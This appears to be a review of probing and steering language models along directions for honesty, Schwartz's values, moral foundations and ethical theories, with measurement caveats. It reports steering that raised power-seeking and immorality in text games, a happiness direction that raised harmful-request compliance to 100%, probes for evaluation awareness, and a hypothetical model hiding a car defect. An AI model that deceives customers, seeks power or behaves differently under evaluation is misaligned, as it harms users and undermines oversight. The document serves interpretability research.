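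Here $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_+$ is the variance of the positive examples summed over every dimension of the activation, and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_-$ is the same for the negative examples. If the invented replies varied only along the difference of means, the ratio would be 1.44/0.74, or about 1.95. If variation in the other dimensions added 7.26 to the denominator, the ratio would fall to 0.18, while $d'$ would stay at 1.97. So the score can separate honest from dishonest replies well even when the signal-to-noise ratio is low.

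Their other main measure is mean alignment, which is how closely the individual pairs point in the same direction as the average. For pair $i$, let $\delta_i$ be the positive activation minus the negative one:

$$\bar c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{v \cdot \delta_i}{\lVert v \rVert\,\lVert \delta_i \rVert}$$

Each term is the cosine of the angle between one pair's difference and the overall direction. Suppose two pairs have differences (5, 1) and (1, 7). They average to (3, 4), and their cosines with that direction are 0.75 and 0.88, so the mean alignment is 0.81. If both differences had been (3, 4), the direction would be the same but the alignment would be 1. Low alignment can be a sign that the pairs contrast different things, such as lying in one pair and leaving something out in another.

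### Steerability: how much the direction changes the output

To measure steerability, a researcher needs an output that can be expressed as a number. Tan and colleagues use questions with two possible answers. For the dealer's model, the answers might be (A) mention the gearbox and (B) leave it out. Before the model computes probabilities, it assigns each possible next token a raw score called a logit. The logit of the answer that expresses the value minus the logit of the other answer is the log-odds of choosing the first over the second:

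$$m = \operatorname{logit}(y_+) - \operatorname{logit}(y_-) = \log\frac{P(y_+)}{P(y_-)}$$

The researcher adds $\lambda v$ to the activations for several values of the multiplier $\lambda$, averages $m$ over the test questions at each value, and fits a straight line to the averages. The slope is the steerability. Tan and colleagues used seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. They preferred log-odds to probabilities because log-odds are likely to change more linearly with the activations, whereas a probability can rise only slightly once it is near 1.

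With invented log-odds of −0.4, 0.1 and 0.8 at multipliers of −1, 0 and +1, the slope is:

$$\frac{(-1)(-0.4) + (0)(0.1) + (1)(0.8)}{(-1)^2 + 0^2 + 1^2} = 0.6$$

Excluding other outputs, the model chooses to disclose 40% of the time at a steering strength of −1, 52% with no steering and 69% at +1. Each unit of steering multiplies the odds of disclosure by about 1.8.

However, studies measure steering in different units. Tan and colleagues multiply the raw difference of means, so a longer difference shifts the activations further at the same multiplier. In the invented example, the difference has length 1.2, so a slope of 0.6 per unit of multiplier equals 0.5 per unit of distance. Gilg and colleagues set the size of the shift as a fraction of the average length of the activations. Slopes from studies that use different units aren't comparable. Even within one study, one direction may have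 a steeper slope than another only because its difference of means is longer.

An average slope can also hide opposite effects. If steering had a slope of 1.5 in 70% of conversations and −1.5 in the other 30%, the average would still be 0.6. Tan and colleagues found such mixed effects in several datasets, where steering moved almost half of the inputs the wrong way. Braun therefore also reports the share of inputs on which steering reduces the target behavior.

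The slope also doesn't show where the model started. A model with log-odds of 1.6, 2.1 and 2.8 has the same slope of 0.6 but discloses the defect 89% of the time without steering. Similarly, *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) points out that the slope stays the same if a new context shifts a straight response line sideways, so that it takes more steering to reach the same behavior.

Adding the direction to an activation automatically raises its score, so a score taken during steering can't be used to check whether the steering worked. To avoid this, Liscio and colleagues ran each conversation, including the reply, through the model again and computed the score from that second pass.

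### Three quantities, and one that they don't measure

| Measure | Calculated from | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Internal score | One activation | How active the direction is on this input |
| Accuracy, AUROC, $d'$, signal-to-noise ratio, mean alignment | Activations for a labeled dataset | How cleanly the model encodes the value in that dataset |
| Steerability | Outputs at several multipliers | How much leverage the direction has on the output |

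Bhattarai and Alhanai found that separability and steerability tend to rise together, but they are different quantities, and neither is the same as how strongly a model holds a value. A model could separate honest from dishonest replies with an AUROC of 0.92 and still hide the gearbox problem from every customer. A high internal score on one conversation might only reflect the customer writing "please be honest with me".

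Steerability is even harder to interpret as strength, because strong attitudes resist change. A steep slope could mean that honesty has a large influence on what the model does, or that a little steering is enough to make the model stop being honest. To show that any of these numbers measures how strongly a model holds honesty, a researcher would have to compare it with another measure, such as how often the model discloses defects in separate tasks or still does so when its instructions discourage it.

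### Cues in the text

A probe can score well by picking up on topic or wording, as the "digital" security texts illustrate. To check for this, researchers can compare the probe with a text-only baseline, a similar classifier trained on the text without the model's activations. For probes that detect unsafe prompts, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests classifiers that use weighted counts of single words, of words and word pairs, or of short character sequences, and one that uses prompt length alone, then takes the best as the baseline. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds a probe on the average of the token vectors before the network's layers process them, which shows how much of the result depends on those layers.

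Word counts are a fairly weak baseline because they leave out most of what a sentence means. Gilg and colleagues therefore also compared their probes with probes trained on the output of a separate model that turns texts into vectors representing their content. The probes on the original models' activations did better. If the baseline had matched them, their score could have come from the content of the tasks, though the models might still have represented their preferences.

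Another check is to test the probe on topics absent from its training data. A probe trained to detect honesty in conversations about gearboxes and brakes should also work on conversations about rust. Gilg and colleagues left out each of 14 topics in turn, and the correlation between their probe's predictions and Qwen-3.5-122B's preferences fell from 0.94 to 0.87. A random split is a less demanding test because near-copies of a conversation can end up in both the training and test sets.

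The answer labels in multiple-choice questions can also act as a cue. Tan and colleagues found that, even with balanced data, models were easier to steer toward an answer when it was "Yes" rather than "No", or when it carried a particular letter, which differed between datasets. Balancing the letters keeps them from determining the direction but doesn't remove this bias, so it helps to report the slope separately for each arrangement of the answers.

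### Probe capacity

A flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself, even from activations that only identify the words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this by first training probes to label each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then created a control task by giving each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can only predict these labels by memorizing which word has which label. Their measure, "selectivity", is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

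A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence that the activations encode parts of speech. Selectivity also changed which layer looked better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

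For the dealer, a control task could assign each car model a label by coin flip and use that label for every conversation about the model. If a probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 for honesty and 0.88 for the coin flips on new conversations about the same cars, much of the 0.92 could come from recognizing cars. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues against such tasks because random labels don't resemble natural language and the best model for them is a pure memorizer. Selectivity therefore helps show what a probe could memorize, but not which information it used on the real task.

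A simpler control is to shuffle the real labels and repeat the whole procedure. AUROC on held-out data should then be close to 0.5, and a clearly higher value suggests that information has leaked from the training set into the test set. Researchers can also shuffle labels within groups to preserve a pattern they want to rule out as an explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which activations from a model's reasoning lead to success when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. All 50 main probes beat controls in which labels were shuffled only among activations at the same position, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

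### Choosing the best result afterwards

Suppose a model's activations contain no information about honesty, and a researcher tests a probe at each of 80 layers on 50 honest and 50 dishonest replies. If the 80 results were independent, the best AUROC would average about 0.64 by chance. Neighboring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the best layer's score would still be too high.

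The remedy is to choose a probe on one dataset and report its result on another. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) computed 480 probe directions, one for each of six datasets at each of 80 layers. It selected the best layer for each dataset by AUROC on one test, then validated the six selected probes on other data. When *Represented but misread* compares models, it always uses the layer two thirds of the way through the network, which avoids choosing a layer for each one. Bhattarai and Alhanai computed separability on one half of each dataset and steerability on the other, so that quirks of particular examples couldn't raise both scores.

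Choosing the most favorable benchmark also makes a direction look stronger than it is. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested directions meant to show whether a model recognizes that it is being evaluated. One had an AUROC of 0.931 on a set of reasoning problems but was below chance on ordinary user conversations, and its median over four benchmarks was 0.485.

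### Random directions

Steering with random directions of the same length helps test whether an effect comes from the direction or just from the size of the push. In tests by Gilg and colleagues, pushes of matched size in a random direction had no effect on which task the model chose. Random directions also help check probe scores. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* compares its probes with random ones that have the same statistics and are applied to the same layer.

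However, this control is easy to pass because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular concept. Steering along it will rarely do anything as specific as making a model disclose a defect. Even if the honesty direction works and random ones don't, the effect could come from politeness or caution mixed into the honest examples. A stricter test would steer by the same distance along directions for politeness and caution and check whether the model mentions the gearbox just as often.

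## Which human values have been found inside models, and does steering them change decisions?

Researchers have found directions in language models for honesty, curiosity, patriotism, all ten of Schwartz's basic values, five kinds of moral concern and two ethical theories. Steering along these directions usually changes what the models write. But researchers have mostly looked for this change in questionnaire answers or judgments about described situations, and seldom in what a model does when carrying out a task.

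Suppose a used-car dealer uses a model to talk to customers, and steering it along an honesty direction raises its rating of honesty from 5 to 6 out of 7. That is a shift in a stated value, so it can't show that the direction governs behavior. If the steered model also judged that a salesperson in a story should mention a failing gearbox, that would be somewhat better evidence. The best evidence would be the model telling a customer about the gearbox.

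### Morality and power in text games

Much of this research goes back to *Representation Engineering*, in which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) described directions for honesty, morality, power, risk and several emotions, mostly in Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat models. For honesty, they ran a model on true statements with instructions to be either honest or dishonest. The resulting direction distinguished the two conditions in new examples more than 90% of the time. They built a second direction from a general set of instructions, asking for truthful or untruthful answers. Adding it while the 13-billion-parameter model answered TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, raised accuracy from 35.9% to 42.4%. Because these are answers to factual questions, they are little evidence of whether the model would volunteer an awkward fact to a customer.

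The same experiments gave early signs that a direction can track a value accurately without having much influence on the model's output. Zou and colleagues compared several methods for finding a direction for utility (how good a situation is for the person in it). Logistic regression distinguished better from worse situations most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing its direction hardly changed what the model wrote. The difference of means did well on both tests. Their immorality direction also became active at the words "use the gun" in a harmless output, so it may have responded to the words' associations rather than to anything the model was about to do.

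Zou and colleagues tested the effect on actions with MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text games in which a model picks its character's actions in pursuit of a goal. The benchmark scores how much reward the model collects, how much power it seeks and how immorally it acts. They used LoRRA, which trains small matrices that alter the activations, rather than simply adding a direction to the activations. They trained the matrices on general instructions unrelated to the games. The table shows average scores over 30 games.

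| Model | Push on immorality and power-seeking | Reward | Power | Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | Up | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| | None | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| | Down | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | Up | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| | None | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| | Down | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Steering the two tendencies down lowered the immorality and power scores by roughly 4% to 7% in both models and barely reduced reward. Steering them up made the smaller model's actions about 10% more immoral but barely affected the larger model. Zou and colleagues report averages without margins of error, so a difference of a point or two may be due to chance. They also seem to have steered both tendencies at once, in which case we can't tell from the scores whether steering power alone would have changed only the power score.

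### Values expressed with and without instructions

Schwartz's ten values are achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism. He arranged them in a circle, where neighboring values such as benevolence and universalism support each other and opposite values such as benevolence and achievement tend to conflict.

A model may express one of these values because of its training or because its instructions say so. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that wrote *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether both cases involve the same direction. They collected 26,334 opening messages that touch on the ten values from real chatbot conversations. A model answered them once without instructions and once with instructions to prioritize a particular value, and GPT-4o-mini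 marked which answers expressed the value. Within each condition, the researchers took the difference of means between the answers that expressed the value and those that didn't. This gave each value an "intrinsic" direction, from the answers without instructions, and a "prompted" direction, from the answers with them.

For the same value, the two directions overlap. To test the parts that don't, Han and colleagues removed from each direction its projection onto the other:

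$$v_{\text{int}\perp} = v_{\text{int}} - \frac{v_{\text{int}} \cdot v_{\text{prompt}}}{v_{\text{prompt}} \cdot v_{\text{prompt}}}\, v_{\text{prompt}}$$

If the intrinsic direction for security were (3, 4) and the prompted direction were (5, 0), the fraction would be 0.6, the shared part would be (3, 0), and the remainder would be (0, 4).

They then gave a steered Qwen2.5-7B Schwartz's own questionnaire, which uses a six-point scale. In English, the intrinsic directions raised the target value's score by an average of 1.86 points and the prompted ones by 2.44. With the overlap removed, the increases were 0.23 and 1.31 points. So the prompted directions contain something extra that makes the model endorse a value more strongly. These effects are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the layer at which steering changed scores on this same questionnaire most.

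Steering also changed free-text answers to dilemmas in which two values conflict, according to a language-model judge that compared them with unsteered answers. Like the questionnaire, this test measures the model's statements about a situation.

The researchers again used MACHIAVELLI to test actions, this time adding the value directions themselves. Steering toward power raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores for power-seeking and ethical violations, and steering toward benevolence lowered both. The main text doesn't give the size of these changes, so it is hard to tell whether they would matter in practice. Still, this is stronger evidence than a questionnaire can provide that a direction named after a value influences what a model does.

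### From abstract descriptions to choices

Value directions usually come from texts that discuss or express a value openly, but a question can involve a value without mentioning it, as a customer's question about a hatchback can involve honesty. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes trained on abstract descriptions of a value also work on concrete events. They used ten values, most of them narrower than Schwartz's: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about each value and 400 unrelated ones. The researchers trained the probes on short explanations of these sentences, in which GPT-4o had rated each word's relevance to the value from 0 to 6.

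Every sentence about a value contained its name, so a probe might have learned little more than to detect that word. The concrete texts test for this. In one, children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, and the word "curiosity" never appears. In all six models (3 to 9 billion parameters), the probes gave higher scores to stories about their own value than to stories about the other nine, and the same was true for written reasons behind decisions.

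This shows that the probes pick up more than the names of the values, but not that they could predict a decision, because a written reason largely reveals the choice. A good text classifier might also recognize curiosity in the diary story, so the comparison with a text-only baseline matters here too.

Zhang and colleagues also steered the models along the probes' directions. The steered models judged whether stories and abstract descriptions were relevant to a value, and chose between two actions in a scenario, such as searching for hidden treasure or going home safely. Steering toward a value made models more likely to call a story relevant to it and to choose the action that expresses it, and steering away had the opposite effect. Steering didn't change judgments about abstract descriptions.

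They suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors inside a model. But the way they selected test items offers a simpler explanation, which they partly acknowledge. They dropped stories and scenarios on which a model already gave a very clear answer, but they did not drop such abstract descriptions. Most answers on the abstract descriptions were close to 0% or 100%. If steering adds 1 to the log-odds that the model calls a text relevant, a probability of 50% rises to 73%, but a probability of 99% rises only to 99.6%. The same steering would therefore appear to have a strong effect on the stories and almost none on the descriptions. Comparing log-odds, or testing abstract descriptions on which the models' answers are less certain, would help to separate the two explanations.

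The selection also limits what the experiment shows about decisions, because the choices that steering changed were ones on which the models were close to undecided. If the dealer's model were nearly certain to leave out the gearbox, the same amount of steering might make no visible difference. The choices were also hypothetical, so even the clear shifts are evidence only about what a model would pick for someone in a story.

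### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory holds that people's moral judgments rest on several distinct concerns, usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity). Care and fairness, which protect individuals, form one cluster, and the other three, which hold groups together, form another. Some psychologists instead argue that all moral judgment is based on perceived harm.

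Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seven were base models, which have only learned to predict text, and the other seven were versions of them trained further to follow instructions. The researchers used about 200 short scenarios per foundation to compute difference-of-means directions, contrasting each foundation with the others or with breaches of social convention that aren't immoral. They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation.

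All five directions separated the posts weakly in every base model. The clearest case was sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B, where the two groups' mean scores were 0.71 standard deviations apart at the best layer. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, that would be an AUROC of about 0.69. For the base models as a whole, the claim is only that every AUROC exceeded 0.55, slightly better than chance. The probes that Liscio and colleagues trained for Schwartz's values did much better, though on different texts.

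Base models already encode the moral foundations, so they must learn these distinctions by predicting text. Further training changed the directions differently in each model, making care easier to separate in Llama-3.1-8B but all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B.

Yu and colleagues next steered each model along each direction and gave it a moral foundations questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers changed nearly linearly with the amount of steering. Adding the care direction raised the model's care score, subtracting it lowered the score, and doubling the amount of steering about doubled the change. However, the researchers had chosen each model's layer by how its answers responded to different amounts of steering, which favors regular patterns.

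They describe these results as control over moral behavior, but every outcome was an answer to a questionnaire. The care direction comes from scenarios about suffering, and the care questions are also about suffering, so steering might raise the scores just by making suffering more prominent in how the model processes the question, without changing how it would weigh suffering against anything else. This may not fully explain the results, because the directions also shifted answers to Schwartz's questionnaire and to a question about political ideology. As in people, more weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity went with more conservative answers. These findings show a broader change, but only in the values the model states.

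Even this kind of steering depends on how researchers build the direction. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) made each direction from a single pair of sentences and applied it at layer 15 in every model. The questionnaire scores each foundation from 6 to 36. A direction meant to contrast loyalty with betrayal raised Gemma 4's loyalty score by 5.7 points, but also raised its purity score by 5.9 and its authority score by 8.4. Reversing the direction should have lowered loyalty by a similar amount, but raised it by 1.0. In two Qwen models, the same direction made all five foundation scores nearly identical.

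Instructions to answer as a certain kind of person worked much better, moving the scores 20 to 33 points in the intended direction on a measure that adds up the changes in both clusters. Andersen and Dichas think their simple construction is a plausible cause of the failure, so the result doesn't contradict Yu's group. The three group-related foundations could be expected to move together, since their scores correlate at 0.64 to 0.67 among the 1,282 Norwegians in the comparison sample. But because they moved together, "the loyalty direction" was a poor name for what Andersen and Dichas had found.

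The study also shows that a questionnaire can be a misleading outcome measure. Three of the six models failed an attention check, in which one question should get a low rating and another a high one. These models scored close to the human average because they gave much the same answer to every question.

### The circle of values

If a set of directions represents human values, the relations between the directions should resemble the relations between the values. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested this with a finer version of Schwartz's theory that places 20 values on the circle, 18 degrees apart. For two values that are $k$ steps apart by the shorter route, the theory predicts a similarity of

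$$T = \cos(18^\circ \times k)$$

The predicted cosine is 0.95 for neighboring values, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. The researchers built directions from questions that each had two answers, one expressing a value and one neutral. They subtracted the average of all 20 directions from each, computed the cosine between every pair, and checked whether the 190 cosines followed the same order as the predictions.

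They did so moderately, and the result depended heavily on the method. The table gives rank correlations with the theory for several methods on Qwen3.5-9B.

| How the researchers obtained the directions | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means on sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Raw activations, for comparison | 0.22 | 0.13 |
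| Optimizing a vector for its effect on the output (three methods) | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

"Sparse features" are components that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the activations, with only a few active at a time. A rank correlation of 0.51 means the theory accounts for about a quarter of the variation in how the pairs rank. The reported p-values, some below one in a trillion, overstate the certainty. They match the values for 190 independent pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each direction appears in 19 of them, so an oddity in one direction affects many pairs.

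The correlations were higher in larger models and lower after instruction tuning. Rewording all the questions and answers didn't change the overall pattern, but the circle might still come from the subject matter. Arguments about benevolence and universalism discuss similar topics, and many of the texts are labeled with several values. When Abootorabi and colleagues favored texts with a single label, the correlations fell, though the differences between methods remained. A model could therefore reproduce part of Schwartz's circle because it has learned how people talk about values, as any good model of text would.

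Vectors optimized for their effect on the output barely reflected the circle, but they were about as good as the better-organized vectors at making the model pick the answer that expresses the target value. So successful steering is weak evidence that a vector represents the value it is named after. The geometry mattered more for side effects. Steering toward one value with the better-organized vectors made answers expressing neighboring values more likely and answers expressing opposing values less likely, relative to the average effect. All of these tests measured a choice between two written answers, which is closer to answering a questionnaire than to taking an action.

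### Does a direction stand for one value or for its neighbors as well?

Researchers name a direction after the examples they used to find it, but those examples may also differ in ways the name doesn't cover, so the direction may mix several concepts. When Zou and colleagues added a happiness direction to LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 0% to 100%, which would be hard to predict from the name. Comparing a direction with random ones can't reveal whether it mixes concepts.

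Xu and Sun (2026) devised a stricter test in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. It compares a direction for one ethical framework with a direction built in the same way for a rival framework. They used Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. A Kantian and a utilitarian might both refuse to deceive a friend, the Kantian because deception treats the friend merely as a means and the utilitarian because it would do more harm than good. A model that reasons in one of these ways should therefore give the corresponding reasons.

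For each theory, the researchers subtracted the activations under a neutral instruction (make a decision and explain it) from those under an instruction to apply the theory. They steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters along each direction as the models responded to moral dilemmas, and another language model scored every response from 0 to 1 for its use of each theory. If $Y_K(v_U)$ is the Kantian score of responses steered with the utilitarian vector, and so on, the specificity of the two vectors is

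$$\text{Spec} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(Y_K(v_K) - Y_K(v_U)\big) + \big(Y_U(v_U) - Y_U(v_K)\big)\Big]$$

In a hypothetical example, the Kantian vector raises the Kantian score from 0.30 to 0.50, the utilitarian vector raises it to 0.48, and random vectors leave it unchanged. Only 0.02 of the Kantian vector's 0.20 gain is specific to Kantian ethics, though the whole gain would seem specific if the only comparison were with random vectors.

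In the main experiment, specificity stayed below 1/12 in all three models at every strength tested. The researchers had set 1/12 beforehand as the smallest useful effect. At the weaker setting, between a fifth and more than half of the paired responses were identical word for word, so no judge could have told them apart. By comparison, telling the models which theory to apply separated the two scores by three quarters of a point to a full point.

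The explanation lies in how similar the two vectors are. Xu and Sun split them into a shared part and a difference:

$$v_K = s + d, \qquad v_U = s - d$$

The difference $d$ accounted for only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length, so the cosine between the two vectors was about 0.84 to 0.90. The shared part $s$ resembled the effect of an instruction to apply an ethical theory without naming one. A vector built this way therefore mostly represents a request to reason ethically.

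Vectors built from instructions for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, which have less in common, did pass the test in all three models at a higher strength. For ethical theories, removing the shared part doesn't solve the problem. Steering along $d$ alone achieved about a tenth of the separation that instructions did, no more than a random push of the same size as the original vectors. Larger pushes along $d$ achieved a quarter to four tenths of the separation from instructions before the quality of the responses suffered too much.

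These findings have limits. The main experiment used only eight dilemmas, and although another 24 gave the same result, they tested only one version of the vectors. A few variants, such as steering at another layer in one model, reached the threshold, but they produced at most about a sixth of the separation that instructions did. The two judge models agreed only weakly on the Kantian score. The study measured the reasons given in written responses, so it doesn't show how the vectors would affect a model's verdicts or actions.

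The problem probably also affects some directions for Schwartz's values. When Han and colleagues subtracted each intrinsic direction from its prompted counterpart, the ten differences pointed in a similar direction, with an average cosine of 0.48. They interpret this common part as compliance with instructions, which has little to do with security or benevolence. It would help explain why the prompted directions changed the questionnaire answers more. A direction that contrasts two instructions, such as Zou and colleagues' honesty direction, should avoid most of this problem because both conditions contain a request. Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of their 20 directions before comparing them, so their results on the circle describe the directions without their common part.

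Reading activations raises the same difficulty. Xu and Sun also trained classifiers to tell the instructed condition from the neutral one, and these gave almost the same directions as the difference of means. A score along such a "Kantian" direction would be high for nearly any explicit ethical reasoning. If the dealer's researcher built an honesty direction by comparing "be honest" with no instruction, a high score might mean only that the conversation has an ethical tone, or that the model is following an instruction about how to behave. Before calling it an honesty score, the researcher should build a kindness direction the same way and check that the honesty score separates honest from dishonest replies better than the kindness score does.

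The experiments on actions have not yet passed a test of this kind. In the MACHIAVELLI games, steering changed power-seeking and ethical violations together, both when Zou and colleagues targeted those two tendencies and when Han and colleagues used directions for power and benevolence. A direction for good and bad conduct in general would produce the same pattern. To show that a power direction influences power-seeking in particular, researchers would have to steer the same model toward a neighboring value on Schwartz's circle, such as achievement, and find that it seeks less power than when steered toward power.

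## Does a clearly encoded direction have more influence on behavior?

Suppose a researcher builds an honesty direction and a kindness direction for the dealer's model, and the honesty examples separate much more cleanly than the kindness examples. This alone doesn't show that honesty has more influence on what the model writes to customers. If values that separate more cleanly usually had more influence, researchers could use separability in recorded activations alone to estimate how much a value influences a model's behavior.

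Most researchers have tested only whether cleaner directions are easier to steer with. Steerability isn't the same as how strongly a model holds a value, so even a perfect correlation between separability and steerability would leave part of the strength hypothesis untested.

### Evidence that cleaner directions steer better

Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that steering worked well for some behaviors and hardly at all for others, and that this variation depended more on the dataset than on the model. Braun looked for the reason in the activations, using 36 multiple-choice datasets on personality and assistant behavior. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples lay further apart along the steering direction. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single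 direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior.

Braun also built vectors for the same behaviors from seven types of prompt. These vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and a behavior that was hard to steer with vectors from one type of prompt tended to be hard to steer with vectors from the others. So the difficulty seems to depend more on the behavior, or on the questions used to test it, than on the particular vector.

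Bhattarai and Alhanai extended the test to six models from three families and 38 datasets (26 on personas, 5 on truthfulness and 7 on safety). Their signal-to-noise ratio compares the squared distance between the two groups' means with the variance within the groups. Its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across models and was 0.76 overall, which accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability. Mean alignment correlated nearly as well, at 0.63 to 0.82. A more elaborate measure, the number of dimensions in which the pairs' differences vary, correlated at only 0.16 to 0.39.

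Each data point in this analysis is one dataset at one layer, so differences between layers or between datasets could produce a misleading correlation. Middle layers might separate examples better and respond better to steering, whatever the behavior, or some datasets might score high on both measures at every layer. Bhattarai and Alhanai adjusted for differences between layers and, separately, for differences between datasets. The correlation was 0.74 after each adjustment, although the rank correlation fell to 0.56 after the adjustment for datasets. So at a given layer, better-separated behaviors are easier to steer, and a given behavior is easier to steer at the layers that separate it better.

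The length of the steering vector might still explain some of this. If the vector is the raw difference of means, a longer one gives a steeper slope, and its squared length is also the numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose a push of one unit of distance along either the honesty or the kindness direction adds 0.5 to the log-odds of disclosing the gearbox, but the honesty vector has length 2.4 and the kindness vector 1.2. The slopes would be 1.2 and 0.6, and with equal variances the signal-to-noise ratio would be four times as high for honesty as for kindness. Separability would predict steerability even though a push of the same size had the same effect in both directions. Slopes per unit of distance would show how much of the correlation comes from length.

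### Influence or measurement error

Bhattarai and Alhanai also asked why separability predicts steerability. Nobody knows the true honesty direction in a real model, so they generated artificial activations in which they had chosen the true direction themselves. Each activation is a sum of feature vectors:

$$x = \alpha v_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \beta_i v_i$$

Here $v_0$ is the target feature, and its amount $\alpha$ comes from one distribution for positive examples and another for negative ones. The other features are noise. Their amounts $\beta_i$ are random, and all but $k$ of them are zero in any one activation. The researchers computed the difference of means $\mu$ as usual and then measured how closely it matched the true direction:

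$$\pi = \frac{\mu \cdot v_0}{\lVert \mu \rVert}$$

With a finite number of examples, the noise doesn't cancel completely. If the difference of means has 3 units along the true direction and 1 unit of leftover noise at right angles to it, $\pi$ is 0.95. With only 1 unit along the true direction and the same noise, $\pi$ falls to 0.71.

The signal-to-noise ratio and mean alignment had rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.90 with $\pi$. Both were only weakly related to the number of active noise features (−0.33) and unrelated to how much the feature directions overlapped (−0.01). In this artificial setting, high separability mostly means that the researcher has found the right direction.

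If the same is true of real models, low separability may reflect a poor measurement rather than a weak value. Honesty and kindness could influence the dealer's model equally while the researcher's kindness examples are noisier, so that the kindness vector points partly the wrong way and steers badly. Better examples would then raise both separability and steerability without changing the model. This is a problem for the strength hypothesis, because testing it requires a measure of the model, not of the researcher's examples. But the artificial activations produce no output, so the test can't show that finding the right direction makes steering work. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that a third factor might explain both.

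### Fifty behaviors with no relation

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found no relation between separation and steering success. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B at one layer toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits, deception, talking like a pirate, writing in capitals and impersonating Marie Curie. To find the direction for each behavior, they combined 20 questions with five prompts that elicit the behavior and five that don't, and took the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of prompts. The steered model then answered open questions, and GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the behavior, from 0 to 100.

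The correlation between separation and the average score was −0.045, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.32 to 0.24 for the 50 behaviors. The correlations in the multiple-choice tests were about 0.7 to 0.8. Chance alone can't easily explain the difference, but the studies measured different things.

| Study | Measure of separation | Measure of steering | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun | Distance between the groups relative to their spread; agreement between pairs | Choice between two given answers | Positive |
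| Bhattarai and Alhanai | Signal-to-noise ratio; agreement between pairs | Change in log-odds between two given answers | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Bas and Novak | Difference between the groups' averages | Average score of free text from a model judge | −0.045 |

The separation measures may be the most important difference. Bas and Novak describe theirs in one place as the difference between the average activations of the positive and negative examples, and in another as the difference between their trait scores. They don't divide by the spread within each group in either description, so the groups could overlap a lot even when the difference is large. In their data, using more examples made the raw activation difference smaller but improved steering, as we would expect if vectors from few examples are long partly because they contain noise.

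The outcome measure is also the level of the behavior under steering rather than the change that steering causes. If steering raises a model's conscientiousness score from 80 to 85 and its deception score from 10 to 60, conscientiousness counts as the more "successful" behavior, although the deception score rose ten times as much.

Scores also depend on the steering coefficient, which Bas and Novak varied from 1 to 20. Scores for the target behavior peaked at low to moderate coefficients, then fell as the text became incoherent. Average coherence was 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting. If better-separated behaviors have longer vectors, their text would become incoherent at a lower coefficient, which would reduce their average scores. Vector length could therefore inflate the correlation in the multiple-choice studies and hide one in this study.

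Finally, the 50 behaviors require different things of the model. Steering toward public figures produced an average score of 51, against 89 when the researchers told the model whom to impersonate. For personality traits, steering scored 91 and instructions scored 88. Marie Curie's answers may be easy to separate from other answers because they mention radium, but adding a vector doesn't supply the facts of her life. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to pick a prewritten answer. Large differences between kinds of behavior could hide a relation, within each kind, between how clearly a direction is encoded and how much it influences behavior.

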